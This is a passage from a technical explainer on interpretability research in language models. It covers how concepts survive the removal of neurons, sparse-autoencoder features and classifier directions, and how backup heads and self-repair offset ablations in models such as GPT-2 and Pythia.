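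In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) extends the measurement to 23 open models. At the same 2.9% rise in loss, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest needed 21.5%. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 286,000, compared with about 14,000 for the smallest. The number also rose with size in Qwen3, OLMo and Granite models, though only by a factor of 1.4 in Granite. Mixture-of-experts models may also look neat partly because of how they sort tokens. In two such models, grouping the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the model's own sorting did. The author had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

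Larger models may therefore have more specialized neurons, yet their concepts may still be harder to remove. If a concept uses more neurons in a larger model, its survival count will tend to rise for that reason alone. Expressing survival counts as shares of all neurons makes models of different sizes easier to compare, though the falling shares in Gemma 3 show that this correction is also imperfect.

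Other researchers doubt how much has changed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's objection does not contradict Cammarata's figures, because researchers can describe what most neurons respond to without knowing how billions of connections between them produce an answer.

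Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, so removing neurons isn't necessarily cruder than removing autoencoder features. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. When they replaced an ablated neuron with a simulation based on its description, they repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could have repaired.

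With descriptions this good, an experimenter could choose neurons by what they do instead of by how selectively they fire. Testing whether the concept "dog" depends on "animal" would require choosing them this way.

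## Experiments that remove learned features and directions

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer another way to choose units by what they do. An experimenter could remove the features for "dog" or the features for "animal" and see which concept the model loses first. But two SAEs trained on the same model can split the same activations into different features, so the order in which concepts are lost may depend on the SAE as well as on the language model.

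### Subtracting a feature

An SAE rewrites an activation vector x as

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + e,

where b is a fixed vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active on this text, and e is the reconstruction error. If the experimenter sets fᵢ to zero and keeps the error, the new vector is

x′ = x − fᵢdᵢ.

Subtracting a feature's contribution, fᵢdᵢ, from the activation x changes nothing where the feature is inactive. If the experimenter instead passes on the autoencoder's output without adding back the reconstruction error e, the result is x − fᵢdᵢ − e, so the model loses both the feature and everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

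Experiments differ in whether they keep the autoencoder's reconstruction error when they remove a feature. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) subtract the feature and keep the error. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) pass on the autoencoder's output at every layer, without the error.

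Leaving out the reconstruction error may cause some of the damage, so the right baseline is a model that runs on reconstructions with no features removed. The omission probably did little harm on the simple questions Deng and colleagues asked. After they removed the features for a country or for a kind of fact, such as capital cities, Gemma 2 2B still answered questions about other countries and facts with 100% accuracy. The omission could matter more on harder questions. A concept that the dictionary reconstructs badly would then look fragile even with none of its features removed.

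Keeping the error can make a concept look robust, because the error may contain part of the concept's signal. Deng and colleagues tried their method on transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. On some translation prompts, they could remove essentially all of the most active features without changing the model's answer, and they suspected that the error was the reason.

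Subtracting a feature also differs from projecting out its direction. If dᵢ has length one, the projection removes (x · dᵢ)dᵢ, where

x · dᵢ = fᵢ + (b + e) · dᵢ + Σ fⱼ(dⱼ · dᵢ), summed over the other features.

Projecting out a feature's direction removes the feature's own contribution and also whatever the reconstruction error and other features contribute along that direction. A model can therefore lose a concept under projection that it keeps when only the feature's own contribution is subtracted.

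### Splitting and absorption

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, one feature often breaks up into several narrower ones, which they call feature splitting. A single feature for weekdays, for example, might become a separate feature for each day.

Suppose a concept has split into five features that each cover a fifth of its uses, and the experimenter has found only one of them. Removing that feature leaves the other four fifths intact, so the concept looks robust. But if every test question comes from the fifth that the feature covers, removing it takes the score to zero and the concept looks fragile.

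Feature absorption has a different cause, which is that training rewards autoencoders for using few features at once. Suppose the model represents "dog" as a + d, where a is a direction common to all animals and d is specific to dogs. A dictionary could describe this with two active features, one for each direction, but training favors a single "dog" feature with the direction a + d. The "animal" feature then does not activate on dogs, although it may still activate on rarer animals that have no feature of their own.

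Absorption can reverse the order in which a model appears to lose concepts. When the "dog" feature has absorbed the direction for "animal", the "animal" feature doesn't activate on text about dogs, so the model can still tell that a dog is an animal after that feature is removed. Removing the "dog" feature subtracts the directions for both concepts, so the model loses the general concept along with the specific one, at least for dogs. Someone who didn't know about absorption might conclude that "animal" depends on "dog".

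Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, call this the hard form of absorption and also describe a soft form, in which both features are active but the general one weakens as the specific one strengthens. They observed the soft form in SAEs trained on image encodings. If it also occurs with text, removing the "animal" feature would do the least damage on the clearest examples of dogs.

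### Features for single tokens

These problems are easiest to study with features whose meaning is clear. Cho and colleagues chose features that respond to a single word and its variants, such as "triangle", "triangles" and "triangular". They analysed 3.9 million features from dictionaries for six models and found that such features are rare. In GPT-2 Small, 91% of them were in the first layer.

For the main ablations, they picked features whose directions pointed most distinctly towards one token's embedding, the vector that represents the token when it enters the model. They subtracted one feature at a time wherever it was active in 4,096 short stretches of web text, and measured the change in that token's logit. As controls, they removed other features from the same dictionary that activated about as strongly. Across seven combinations of model and dictionary, removing single-token features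 lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls did in 178 of the 208 layers.

A statistically significant drop can be very small. In Gemma-2-2B with Google's GemmaScope dictionaries, the median drop was 0.0024 logits, which lowers a token's odds against a token whose logit is unchanged by about 0.24%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the median drop was 0.374 logits, which lowers those odds by about 31%.

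The result also depends on which token's prediction the experimenter measures. A feature for "triangle" is active when the model has just read "triangle", but the logits at that position are predictions for the next token. An experiment that measures the logit for "triangle" there is therefore measuring how likely the model is to repeat the word. After the feature is removed, the model could be less likely to repeat the word and still be able to answer questions about triangles.

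The damage varied with the kind of token:

| Kind of token | Mean change in logit | Features that changed the logit by more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and digits | −0.522 | 58% |
| Function words | −0.220 | 38% |
| Proper nouns | −0.070 | 13% |
| Content nouns | −0.063 | 13% |
| Abbreviations | −0.033 | 9% |

Numbers look the most fragile here, but each result averages over several models, dictionaries and layers. Removing one feature also doesn't show how many features could be removed before the model loses a token.

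The result for function words depends heavily on the dictionary. Cho and colleagues compared two dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B by counting how many later layers removing each feature disturbed. The counts agreed to within two layers for 93% of feature pairs for code and maths tokens, but for only 29% of pairs for function words. In one late layer, removing the feature for "al", as in "et al.", lowered the token's logit by 0.38 with one dictionary and by 2.72 with the other.

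The effect of a removal also depended on the layer, and the pattern varied between models. In Gemma-2-2B, removals in the last quarter of the layers lowered the logit 13 to 30 times as much as removals in the first quarter, while early removals disturbed the following layers more. Llama-3.1-8B showed no such rise. Its largest average drop, 1.83 logits, came in the second layer, and the drop in the second-to-last layer was 0.11.

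### Is the redundancy in the model or in the dictionary?

Cho and colleagues also checked whether the token kept its rank among the model's candidates. They applied the model's output vectors directly to the altered residual stream, a technique called the logit lens. They counted a token as recovered if its average rank number at most doubled, with some allowance for tokens near the top. Tokens recovered for 96% to 98% of the features from LlamaScope, a family of dictionaries for Llama models, compared with 62% and 71% of the GemmaScope features on the two Gemma 2 models. They conclude that LlamaScope's features are locally redundant, meaning that other features compensate for the missing one.

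This comparison can't separate the effect of the dictionary from the effect of the model. Cho and colleagues tested LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model of the same size, and they tested no other family on those two models. They did compare GemmaScope with BatchTopK, a community-made family, on the same Gemma models. For 627 pairs of features with the same token, recovery was 65.6% and 67.5%, respectively, a difference that chance could easily explain.

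The researchers read the token's rank at the same layer where they had removed the feature, before any later layer had run, so "recovery" doesn't mean that some part of the model responded to the removal. A high recovery rate shows only that the subtracted vector was too small to change the rank much. The feature may still be important, since the supposedly redundant features of Llama-3.1-8B had the largest median effect on the final logit of all seven combinations.

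Part of the gap may come from how the models score tokens. Gemma models use the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, while Llama-3.1-8B uses separate sets. The logit lens may therefore rank the current token low in Llama's early layers to begin with. Unlike a token that starts at rank 3, one that starts at rank 20,000 can fall thousands of places and still count as recovered.

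Another experiment in the same study gives better evidence that the dictionary matters. For one early layer of Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal size that differed in k, the number of features used for each token. Removing a single-token feature lowered the logit by an average of 0.152 at k = 25, 0.094 at k = 50, 0.060 at k = 75 and 0.036 at k = 100. The language model was the same in every case, so the fourfold difference must come from how the dictionaries divide up the signal. Dictionaries that give each feature its own activation threshold, instead of using a fixed k, showed no such trend.

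Features outside the list of single-token features also carry some of a token's signal, possibly because of feature splitting. Cho and colleagues removed the other features whose directions were closest to the token's embedding, although most were much less closely aligned with it. In the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the token's logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for removing the single-token features.

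Retraining the same kind of autoencoder from a different random starting point can also change how much damage removing its features does. In the copying experiment on Gemma 2 2B, it nearly doubled the damage in one case. Broader statistics may vary less. Grandien and colleagues trained autoencoders from three starting points each, and the number of features that belonged to a hierarchy usually varied by only a few percent.

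To show that a token's redundancy is a property of the model, an experimenter would have to remove every feature that points towards the token, repeat this with several dictionaries, and measure the final output each time. They would also have to check that the signal did not remain in the dictionaries' reconstruction error. If the token survived these tests, the model itself would probably have a backup for it.

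### Parent and child features

Since one feature rarely covers a whole concept, Deng and colleagues removed groups of features. They ran Gemma 2 2B on prompts such as "The capital city of China is" and linked features in neighbouring layers whose activations rose and fell together over the prompt. They left out features active on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text, because such features tend to be generic and hard to interpret. In preliminary tests, removing these common features made the output incoherent. A linked group often corresponded to a single country, word or relation.

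The intact model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. With the group of features for China removed, the model still named a capital city, but the wrong one, and its top answers were Madrid (39%), Warsaw (10%) and Rome (9.5%). With the group for capital cities removed instead, the model kept China but lost the relation between a country and its capital, and its top answers were "the", "China", "Beijing" and "Shanghai", none above 12%. Either part of the fact can therefore fail first, depending on which group is removed.

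Removing the group for "first letter" gave a result closer to a hierarchy, in which the more general concept outlasts the more specific one. The intact model gave "B" a probability of 62% as the first letter of "break". After the removal, its top five answers were "K" (30%), "E", "k", "A" and "e", which are all letters in "break", so the model seems to have lost "first" and kept "letter". The result for "like" fit this pattern less well, because the top answer was "A", which is not in the word. The prompt also still contained the word "letter", which may be enough to make single letters likely without any general knowledge of letters.

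A side experiment with animals fits the model of shared and exclusive units. Deng and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B for the class, order and family of 26 animals, from the broadest category to the narrowest. For a given species, the features behind the class answer were generally a subset of those behind the order answer, which were in turn a subset of those behind the family answer. More specific questions therefore seemed to use the same features as general ones, plus some others. But Gemma did poorly on these questions, and the nesting alone doesn't show that removing the shared features would destroy the specific answers.

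Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, built features directly out of neurons. They recorded the activations of a feed-forward layer in a matrix A, with one column for each token, and approximated it as

A ≈ ZY.

Each column of Z is a feature made from a small share of the neurons, and the non-negative entries of Y give the strength of each feature in each token. Factorising Z again with fewer columns merges narrow features into broader ones, the reverse of splitting. The features for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own.

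To test this structure, Shafran and colleagues amplified neurons instead of removing them. With the prompt "I think that", amplifying the core neurons in GPT-2 Large raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying Monday's own neurons raised the logit of "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered the logits of the other six days. Results for other days were less clear-cut. Tuesday's neurons raised "Tuesday" by only 0.5, and Thursday's also raised "Wednesday".

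This arrangement looks like the one in which "dog" and "cat" share units for "animal", but amplification can't show whether "Monday" depends on the core. The neurons specific to "Monday" might be enough on their own. Removing the core would show whether the model can still produce "Monday" without it.

A broader test of parent and child features in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B also used amplification. On average, the parent promoted 46% of the tokens that its children promoted in Llama and 37% in Gemma, compared with 5% and 0% for unrelated features. Parents therefore missed more than half of their children's tokens on average, even though the test allowed each parent 50 tokens and each child only 10. Some of the overlap is also built into the method, because the second factorisation describes each child as a mixture of parents, and the comparison with unrelated features doesn't control for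 this.

Grandien and colleagues measured which features are active together on images, without removing features or adding signal. They linked a general feature to a specific one if the general feature was usually active when the specific one was. A standard autoencoder produced sensible families that covered about a third of its features, but most families had only two levels. An autoencoder with a built-in hierarchy kept parent and child features active together, but the children were often no more specific than their parents.

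One parent feature in their study covered both swimming pools and billiard tables, apparently because the image encoder had learned from captions containing the word "pool". Removing such a feature would damage two unrelated concepts, and an experimenter who saw only the damage might think both depended on a more general concept.

### Erasing a property one direction at a time

An experimenter who doesn't want to rely on a dictionary can start from labelled examples. Iterative nullspace projection does this in five steps:

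1. Collect activation vectors for two groups of words, such as verbs in the past and present tense.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the groups apart, and scale its weights to a vector w₁ of length one.
3. Replace every activation vector x with x − (x · w₁)w₁, which removes the direction that the classifier used.
4. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors, and project out its direction w₂ as well.
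5. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than chance on words it hasn't seen.

The number of directions removed by then is a kind of survival count. The directions are removed in greedy order, and the readout is a classifier.

This number depends on how the experimenter chooses the directions to remove, so it is not a count of copies. Suppose a property y is either +1 or −1, and two coordinates both carry it. The first, x₁, is y plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the second, x₂, is y plus noise with a standard deviation of 2. The best linear classifier gives x₁ four times the weight of x₂ and is right 87% of the time. After the experimenter projects out its direction, a second classifier is still right 65% of the time, so the count is two. If the experimenter had instead removed the direction between the averages for y = +1 and y = −1, the averages would have coincided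 and no linear classifier could have beaten chance, so the count for the same data would have been one.

Properties with more values can also need more directions. The averages of two groups differ along one direction, while the averages for the seven weekdays can differ along as many as six. A higher count of directions for weekdays than for tense therefore wouldn't show that the model stores weekdays more redundantly.

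Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, found that representing whether a word starts with a vowel or consonant sound seems to need only one direction. English uses "an" before a vowel sound and "a" before a consonant sound, whatever the spelling, as in "an hour" and "a university". For each model, they trained classifiers on the embeddings of about 9,000 tokens whose spelling agrees with their sound, then tested them on exceptions such as "hour" and "unique". The classifiers got all 41 exceptions right for a Llama model, 39 of 41 for a Qwen model and 49 of 50 for a Gemma model.

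After Kim and Lee projected out the classifier's direction, new classifiers scored between 38% and 52% on ordinary words held out of training, no better than chance. A more flexible classifier also scored near chance. Llama's second linear classifier still got 30 of the 41 exceptions right, so a little of the signal may remain.

This is very different from sentiment, domain and tense, which *From Isolation to Entanglement* found spread over many SAE features. But the choice between "a" and "an" is an easy case, because it has only two values and Kim and Lee looked for it in embeddings, before any layer had processed the text. The same property might take up more directions in later layers.

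A property that can be erased by removing one direction may still survive the removal of many neurons. One direction can involve thousands of coordinates, and removing those at random would weaken the signal only gradually. The property would then fail on the first removal in an experiment on directions but quite late in an experiment on neurons.

### Erasing several properties in turn

When an experimenter erases one property after another, the second looks more fragile than it would have if it had been erased first. Suppose the directions for tense and grammatical number are u and v, both of length one, with a cosine of c between them. Removing u shortens v to √(1 − c²). If c is 0.8, v keeps only 0.6 of its length, so number loses 40% of its signal before the experimenter tries to erase it. With equal noise in every direction, a classifier for number that was right 97.7% of the time would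 now be right 88.5% of the time. Erasing number first weakens the tense signal instead.

The second removal can even undo part of the first. After the experimenter removes u, the vector y = x − (x · u)u has no component along u. Removing v then gives z = y − (y · v)v, and

z · u = −c(y · v),

which is generally not zero unless u and v are at right angles. Part of the direction for tense has come back. Training the second classifier on the altered vectors normally avoids this, because its direction will be at right angles to u. But the experimenter then erases only the part of number that doesn't overlap with tense, and has already counted the overlap as part of tense.

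The choice of test can matter as much as the removal procedure. *Is Probing All You Need?* (Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty, 2023) compared two ways of extending iterative nullspace projection to several grammatical properties in BERT. One method did better when tested with trained classifiers, while the other did better on an odd-word-out test that requires no training.

### Whether the model uses what a classifier can read

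A property can also remain in the vectors after a classifier stops finding it, so an experimenter who relies on the classifier alone could wrongly record the property as lost. Levy and colleagues used a related method, which searches for the most informative directions and projects them out, to erase gender stereotypes from BERT's word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating stereotypically male and female words fell from 99.95% to 48.7%, but the words still clustered by stereotype. The correlation between a word's original bias and the share of biased words among its 100 nearest neighbours fell only from 0.638 to 0.601.

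Neither test shows whether the model uses the property. Testing this requires changing the vectors and observing the output, as Kim and Lee did with invented words. They created embeddings that resembled those of real words, removed the component along the direction for "a" and "an", and added back a chosen amount. They placed each invented word in a Chinese sentence for the model to translate. As the amount rose, all three models switched from preferring "a" to preferring "an". The models had never seen these words, so they couldn't have memorised the right article.

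The article comes before the word that determines it, so the model has to predict that word first. Kim and Lee found the corresponding direction at the position where the model chooses the article. Changing the component along this direction in a late layer flipped 84% to 90% of the choices at best. Both experiments set the component to a new value instead of leaving it at zero, so they show that the models use the direction, but not how well the models would perform without it.

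The same direction had little effect on the models' answers to direct questions about whether an invented word begins with a vowel sound or a consonant sound. The answers changed much less than the articles did, and not consistently in the expected way. Removing the direction might therefore disrupt the choice between "a" and "an" while leaving answers about pronunciation mostly intact. In that case, the concept of a vowel sound would count as lost in a test of article choice but not in a test that asks about pronunciation.

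## How the rest of the model compensates, at once and after retraining

A concept can survive the loss of units that carry it if later layers offset part of the damage, which researchers call self-repair. This happens while the model processes a single text, without any change to its weights. Retraining, which updates the weights, can bring back even a concept that the damaged model had lost completely.

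### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair by comparing two measures of how much a layer matters. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. A layer's direct effect is how much its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. Without self-repair, it ought to be at least as large, because ablation also deprives later layers of whatever they needed from the missing one.

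Ablating one attention layer changed later layers in two ways. In the examples McGrath and colleagues show, a later attention layer added more to the answer's logit than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. The researchers named the first change after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

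DeepMind trained this model without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. Dropout would have been an obvious explanation for backup parts in the model, so the compensation must have some other cause.

After a removal, the remaining components can raise the answer's logit either by adding more to it or by subtracting less from it. Only adding more looks like a backup copy of the concept, and the final output alone isn't enough to tell which of the two happened.

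### Backup heads in a name-completion task

Much of the research since then uses indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The score, or margin, is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, does this task. They found three primary heads that copy the right name to the output, and eight backup heads that do more of this copying when the primary heads are removed.

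Gong and colleagues measured the damage from removing these heads, starting from an average margin of 2.57 logits.

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate effects | Damage when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all 11 heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The interaction between the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72, and a positive interaction is typical of redundancy. With all 11 heads removed, about half of the margin remains and the model still gets 71% of the prompts right, so other parts of the model must also support the answer.

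The drop is only 0.28 because the contributions of the remaining heads change substantially. In the intact model, the primary heads contribute 2.52 logits directly to the margin, the backups contribute 0.57, and the other 133 heads together subtract 0.77. After the primary heads are removed, the backups contribute 1.68 and the other heads add 0.39. The backups therefore make up 1.11 logits of the loss, and the other heads, which nobody had labelled as backups, make up slightly more, 1.16. Some of these other heads normally push the right name down, so part of their shift probably comes from pushing it down less.

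To find backups without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues score each head u by how much its effect grows once a chosen set S of other heads is gone:

growth(u) = E[δ(u | S)] − E[δ(u)].

δ(u) is the change in the logits from removing u alone, δ(u | S) is the further change from removing it after S, and E measures the size of a change v:

E[v] = the average over texts of Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²,

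where pᵢ is the intact model's probability for token i and v̄ = Σ pᵢvᵢ. This is a variance. It gives most weight to the tokens that the model considered likely, and it ignores any shift that moves all logits equally, since such a shift leaves the probabilities unchanged.

No single-head score from the intact model can pick out a completely dormant backup. Gong and colleagues' proof uses a simple imagined model, whose logits are

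z = z₀ + [q + (1 − q)b]w.

Here q is 1 while the primary heads are present and 0 once they are gone, b is the backup's activation, and w is a direction that favours the right answer. While q is 1, the term with b is zero, so removing the backup or changing it slightly has no effect. Once q is 0, the answer depends entirely on b.

In GPT-2, the growth score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time (an AUC of 0.941, where 0.5 is guessing). The best single-head score from the intact model had an AUC of 0.665. Measuring each head's effect only after the primary heads were removed gave 0.758, because heads that had mattered all along took many of the top ranks. Even so, only four of the eight backups were among the growth score's top eight heads, and six were among its top 20.

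Real backups are also less hidden than the one in the proof. Those in GPT-2 contribute a little in the intact model, and they attend to the right name. Ranking heads by that attention alone gave an AUC of 0.96, though this requires knowing what to look for. Ranking them by how closely their activity correlates with that of the primary heads gave 0.93. The second ranking works because it compares pairs of heads, which a single-head score can't do.

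Two control experiments suggest that the backup heads respond specifically to the loss of the primary heads, and that their response limits the damage. Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads at a similar depth, choosing sets whose removal did similar damage. The growth score then ranked the eight backups worse than chance, with an average AUC of 0.40. They also removed the primary heads while holding the backups at their normal outputs, so that the backups couldn't respond, and the margin fell by a further 0.57 logits.

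### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the units that respond when another unit is removed were already reacting to that unit in the intact model. On this account, nothing switches on after the removal, although the word "backup" suggests a part that waits until it is needed.

In one study, four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters classified statements as true or false. Each statement had a true and a false version that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the answer.

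Ahmad and colleagues then put every possible ablation of a core neuron on one scale. If the neuron's activation is a on a statement and a′ on the statement's partner, and m is the midpoint between them, then replacing the activation with v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a).

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes its information about true and false, and −1 gives it the value for the opposite verdict.

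Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, with an average of 2. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0, which removes the signal. Zero ablation gives a dose of −2 on true statements, which inverts the signal and goes further than a full swap, and a dose of +2 on false statements, which doubles the normal signal. This is another reason zero and mean ablation can give different survival counts.

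The next step was to measure how much a later unit r contributes to the right verdict at each dose. The researchers held the core at dose λ, gave r the value it would have on the partner statement, and recorded how far the margin between the right and wrong verdicts fell. They found that this contribution, E, follows a nearly straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

"Own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no information, and γ is its fixed response to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with negative γ a counterweight, since it contributes more as the core's signal weakens. They call a unit with positive γ a relay, since it passes the core's signal on.

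One neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B is a clear counterweight. For true statements, its fitted line has an own value of −0.33 and a γ of −0.73, so in the intact model it works against the right verdict by 1.06 logits. At a dose of 0 this falls to 0.33 logits, and at −1 the neuron supports the right verdict by 0.40. An experimenter who saw only the intact and ablated models might think that the neuron had begun to compensate for the ablation.

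Of 81 later units that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 followed the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. The ratio may not hold for other units, because the researchers chose units whose output weights raise or lower words such as "true" and "false". Following the law means only that a unit's slope was reliably different from zero. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at doses of ½ and −½, depending on the model, but joining neighbouring measurements predicted those half doses better. The evidence that the response is smooth is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is straight. The response levels off beyond a dose of −1.

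The models' weights provide some independent support for a fixed connection. In the four models, units whose input weights more closely matched the direction that the core writes to tended to have a larger γ, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the name-completion task, using two of GPT-2's three primary heads as the core. Seven of the ten heads in later layers followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. They label five of these backups, although one of the five is not among the eight that Gong and colleagues used. The strongest response, seven times the next largest, came from a copy-suppression head, which lowers the logit of a name the model is about to repeat.

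The two studies don't agree on every head. Gong and colleagues used head 6 in layer 10 as an example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 logits when the primary heads were removed. In the other study, its slope was −0.012, too small to distinguish from zero. The results may differ because Gong and colleagues measured direct contributions after zeroing, while the other study measured total effects under a swap.

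### Do the two accounts conflict?

They would conflict if backups switched on at a threshold. The first few removals would then do their full damage, and the margin would stop falling, or even recover, once the backups started. If the response is proportional, the backups compensate somewhat from the first removal.

Measurements by Gong and colleagues suggest that backup heads respond in proportion to the loss of the primary heads, even when the backups are ones they describe as dormant. They scaled down the primary heads' outputs in four equal steps and measured the average damage from removing one backup at each point. The damage rose almost evenly, from 0.047 logits to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, with no sign of a threshold.

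The dormant backup in their proof also fits the affine law. If q falls gradually from 1 to 0, a backup with b = 1 contributes 1 − q, a straight line with an own value of 1 and a γ of −1. It contributes nothing in the intact model and steadily more as the primary heads weaken. Ahmad and colleagues would call it a counterweight, because their definition depends only on the sign of γ. The label therefore covers both units that oppose the right answer in the intact model and units that support it less than they could.

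For the order in which concepts are lost, the gap between a unit's direct contribution and the drop in margin after its removal matters more than whether another unit switches on. Suppose a unit contributes 3 logits directly, but removing it lowers the margin by only 2. A backup unit that adds 1 logit after the removal could explain the gap, and so could an opposing unit that normally subtracts 1 logit but stops after the removal.

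| | With an opponent | With a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from removing the primary unit | 2 | 2 |
| Damage from removing the other unit | −1 | 0 |
| Damage from removing both | 2 | 3 |
| Interaction | +1 | +1 |

The interaction is the same for a backup and an opponent, so a positive interaction doesn't prove that a concept has a second copy. We can distinguish the two by removing each alone from the intact model, since removing an opponent raises the score. By this test, the eight backups in GPT-2 are real backups as a group, because removing them lowers the score by 0.30 logits.

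Successive removals also have different effects. Let s be the share of the primary units that remain, and P their direct contribution when all are present. If an opponent takes back a fixed part c of the signal, the margin is

(P − c)s.

It reaches half of its starting value when half of the primary units are gone, exactly as it would with no opponent. An opponent of this kind makes each removal look less harmful than the unit's direct contribution suggests, but it doesn't raise the survival count if the threshold is a fraction of the intact score. With a backup that can supply up to B, the margin is

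Ps + B(1 − s),

so B remains after the last primary unit has gone. If B is above the threshold, the concept survives until the experimenter reaches the backup too.

Opponents affect the count when the removal order includes them, because removing one raises the score. That may be one reason some removals made Llama 2 better at naming people's mothers in Liu and colleagues' experiments, although they didn't test this explanation.

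### A caution about pairs of heads

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, looked for redundant and synergistic pairs of heads behind sycophancy, the tendency to put agreeing with a user ahead of accuracy. In one condition, they had Gemma-2-9B-it play a person who agrees for the sake of harmony. They measured damage by KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's next-token probabilities move.

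Removing heads 3 and 9 in layer 22 together caused damage of 0.032, while the damage from removing each one separately added up to 0.018. For heads 10 and 11 in the same layer, the joint damage was 0.004 and the sum was 0.019. Jain and colleagues call the first pair synergistic and the second redundant, but the labels should be swapped, because joint damage greater than the sum is a sign of redundancy.

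Even the corrected labels are uncertain, because the ratios for these pairs, 1.7 and 0.2, could arise from heads whose effects on the logits simply add. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. If two equally strong heads push the logits the same way without interacting, removing both would do four times the damage of removing one, which is twice the sum of their separate damages. If they push in opposite directions, the effects of removing them would partly cancel. Measuring damage as a logit margin largely avoids this problem.

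### Repair in small and large models

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) found that self-repair is much weaker in large models, at least for the name-completion task. The paper compared six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. Self-repair can therefore distort comparisons between models, as well as complicate the survival counts for each one.

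They damaged the retrieval heads, which find the right name in the prompt and raise its logit, and accounted for the result with

H = D − R − B − N.

D, the deficit, is the direct contribution that the damaged heads lost. R, the release, is how much less the copy-suppression heads subtract. B is the net change in all other contributions, including those of the remaining retrieval heads. N corrects for how the model rescales the residual stream before computing the logits. H, the harm, is the loss that remains in the final margin.

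Removing the same number of heads takes different amounts off the margin in different models, so Gupta and colleagues compared the models at the same deficit of 0.5 logits. Pythia-410M made up for all of it and ended about 0.05 logits above its normal margin, while Pythia-12B ended about 0.38 logits below its own. Their normal margins are almost the same, 4.31 and 4.32 logits, so the size of the starting margin doesn't explain the difference.

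Much of the gap between these two models comes from release. The copy-suppression heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits in Pythia-410M but only 0.2 in Pythia-12B, so the larger model has little suppression to release. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models favour the right name too strongly in their middle layers, then correct this overshoot with suppression. Overshoot and suppression broadly developed together during training, but the researchers didn't intervene in training to test the idea.

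The models in between show that size alone doesn't determine how the repair works. In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues used new prompts and aimed for larger deficits, of about 0.8 logits.

| Pythia model | Deficit (D) | Release (R) | Other components (B) | Rescaling (N) | Harm (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
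| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models repaired everything. Pythia-410M did so mainly through release, while nearly all of the repair in the 1B and 1.4B models came from other components. Harm jumped between 1.4B and 2.8B, so these results look more like a step than a steady decline. With only one trained model of each size, it's hard to know whether the step would appear again.

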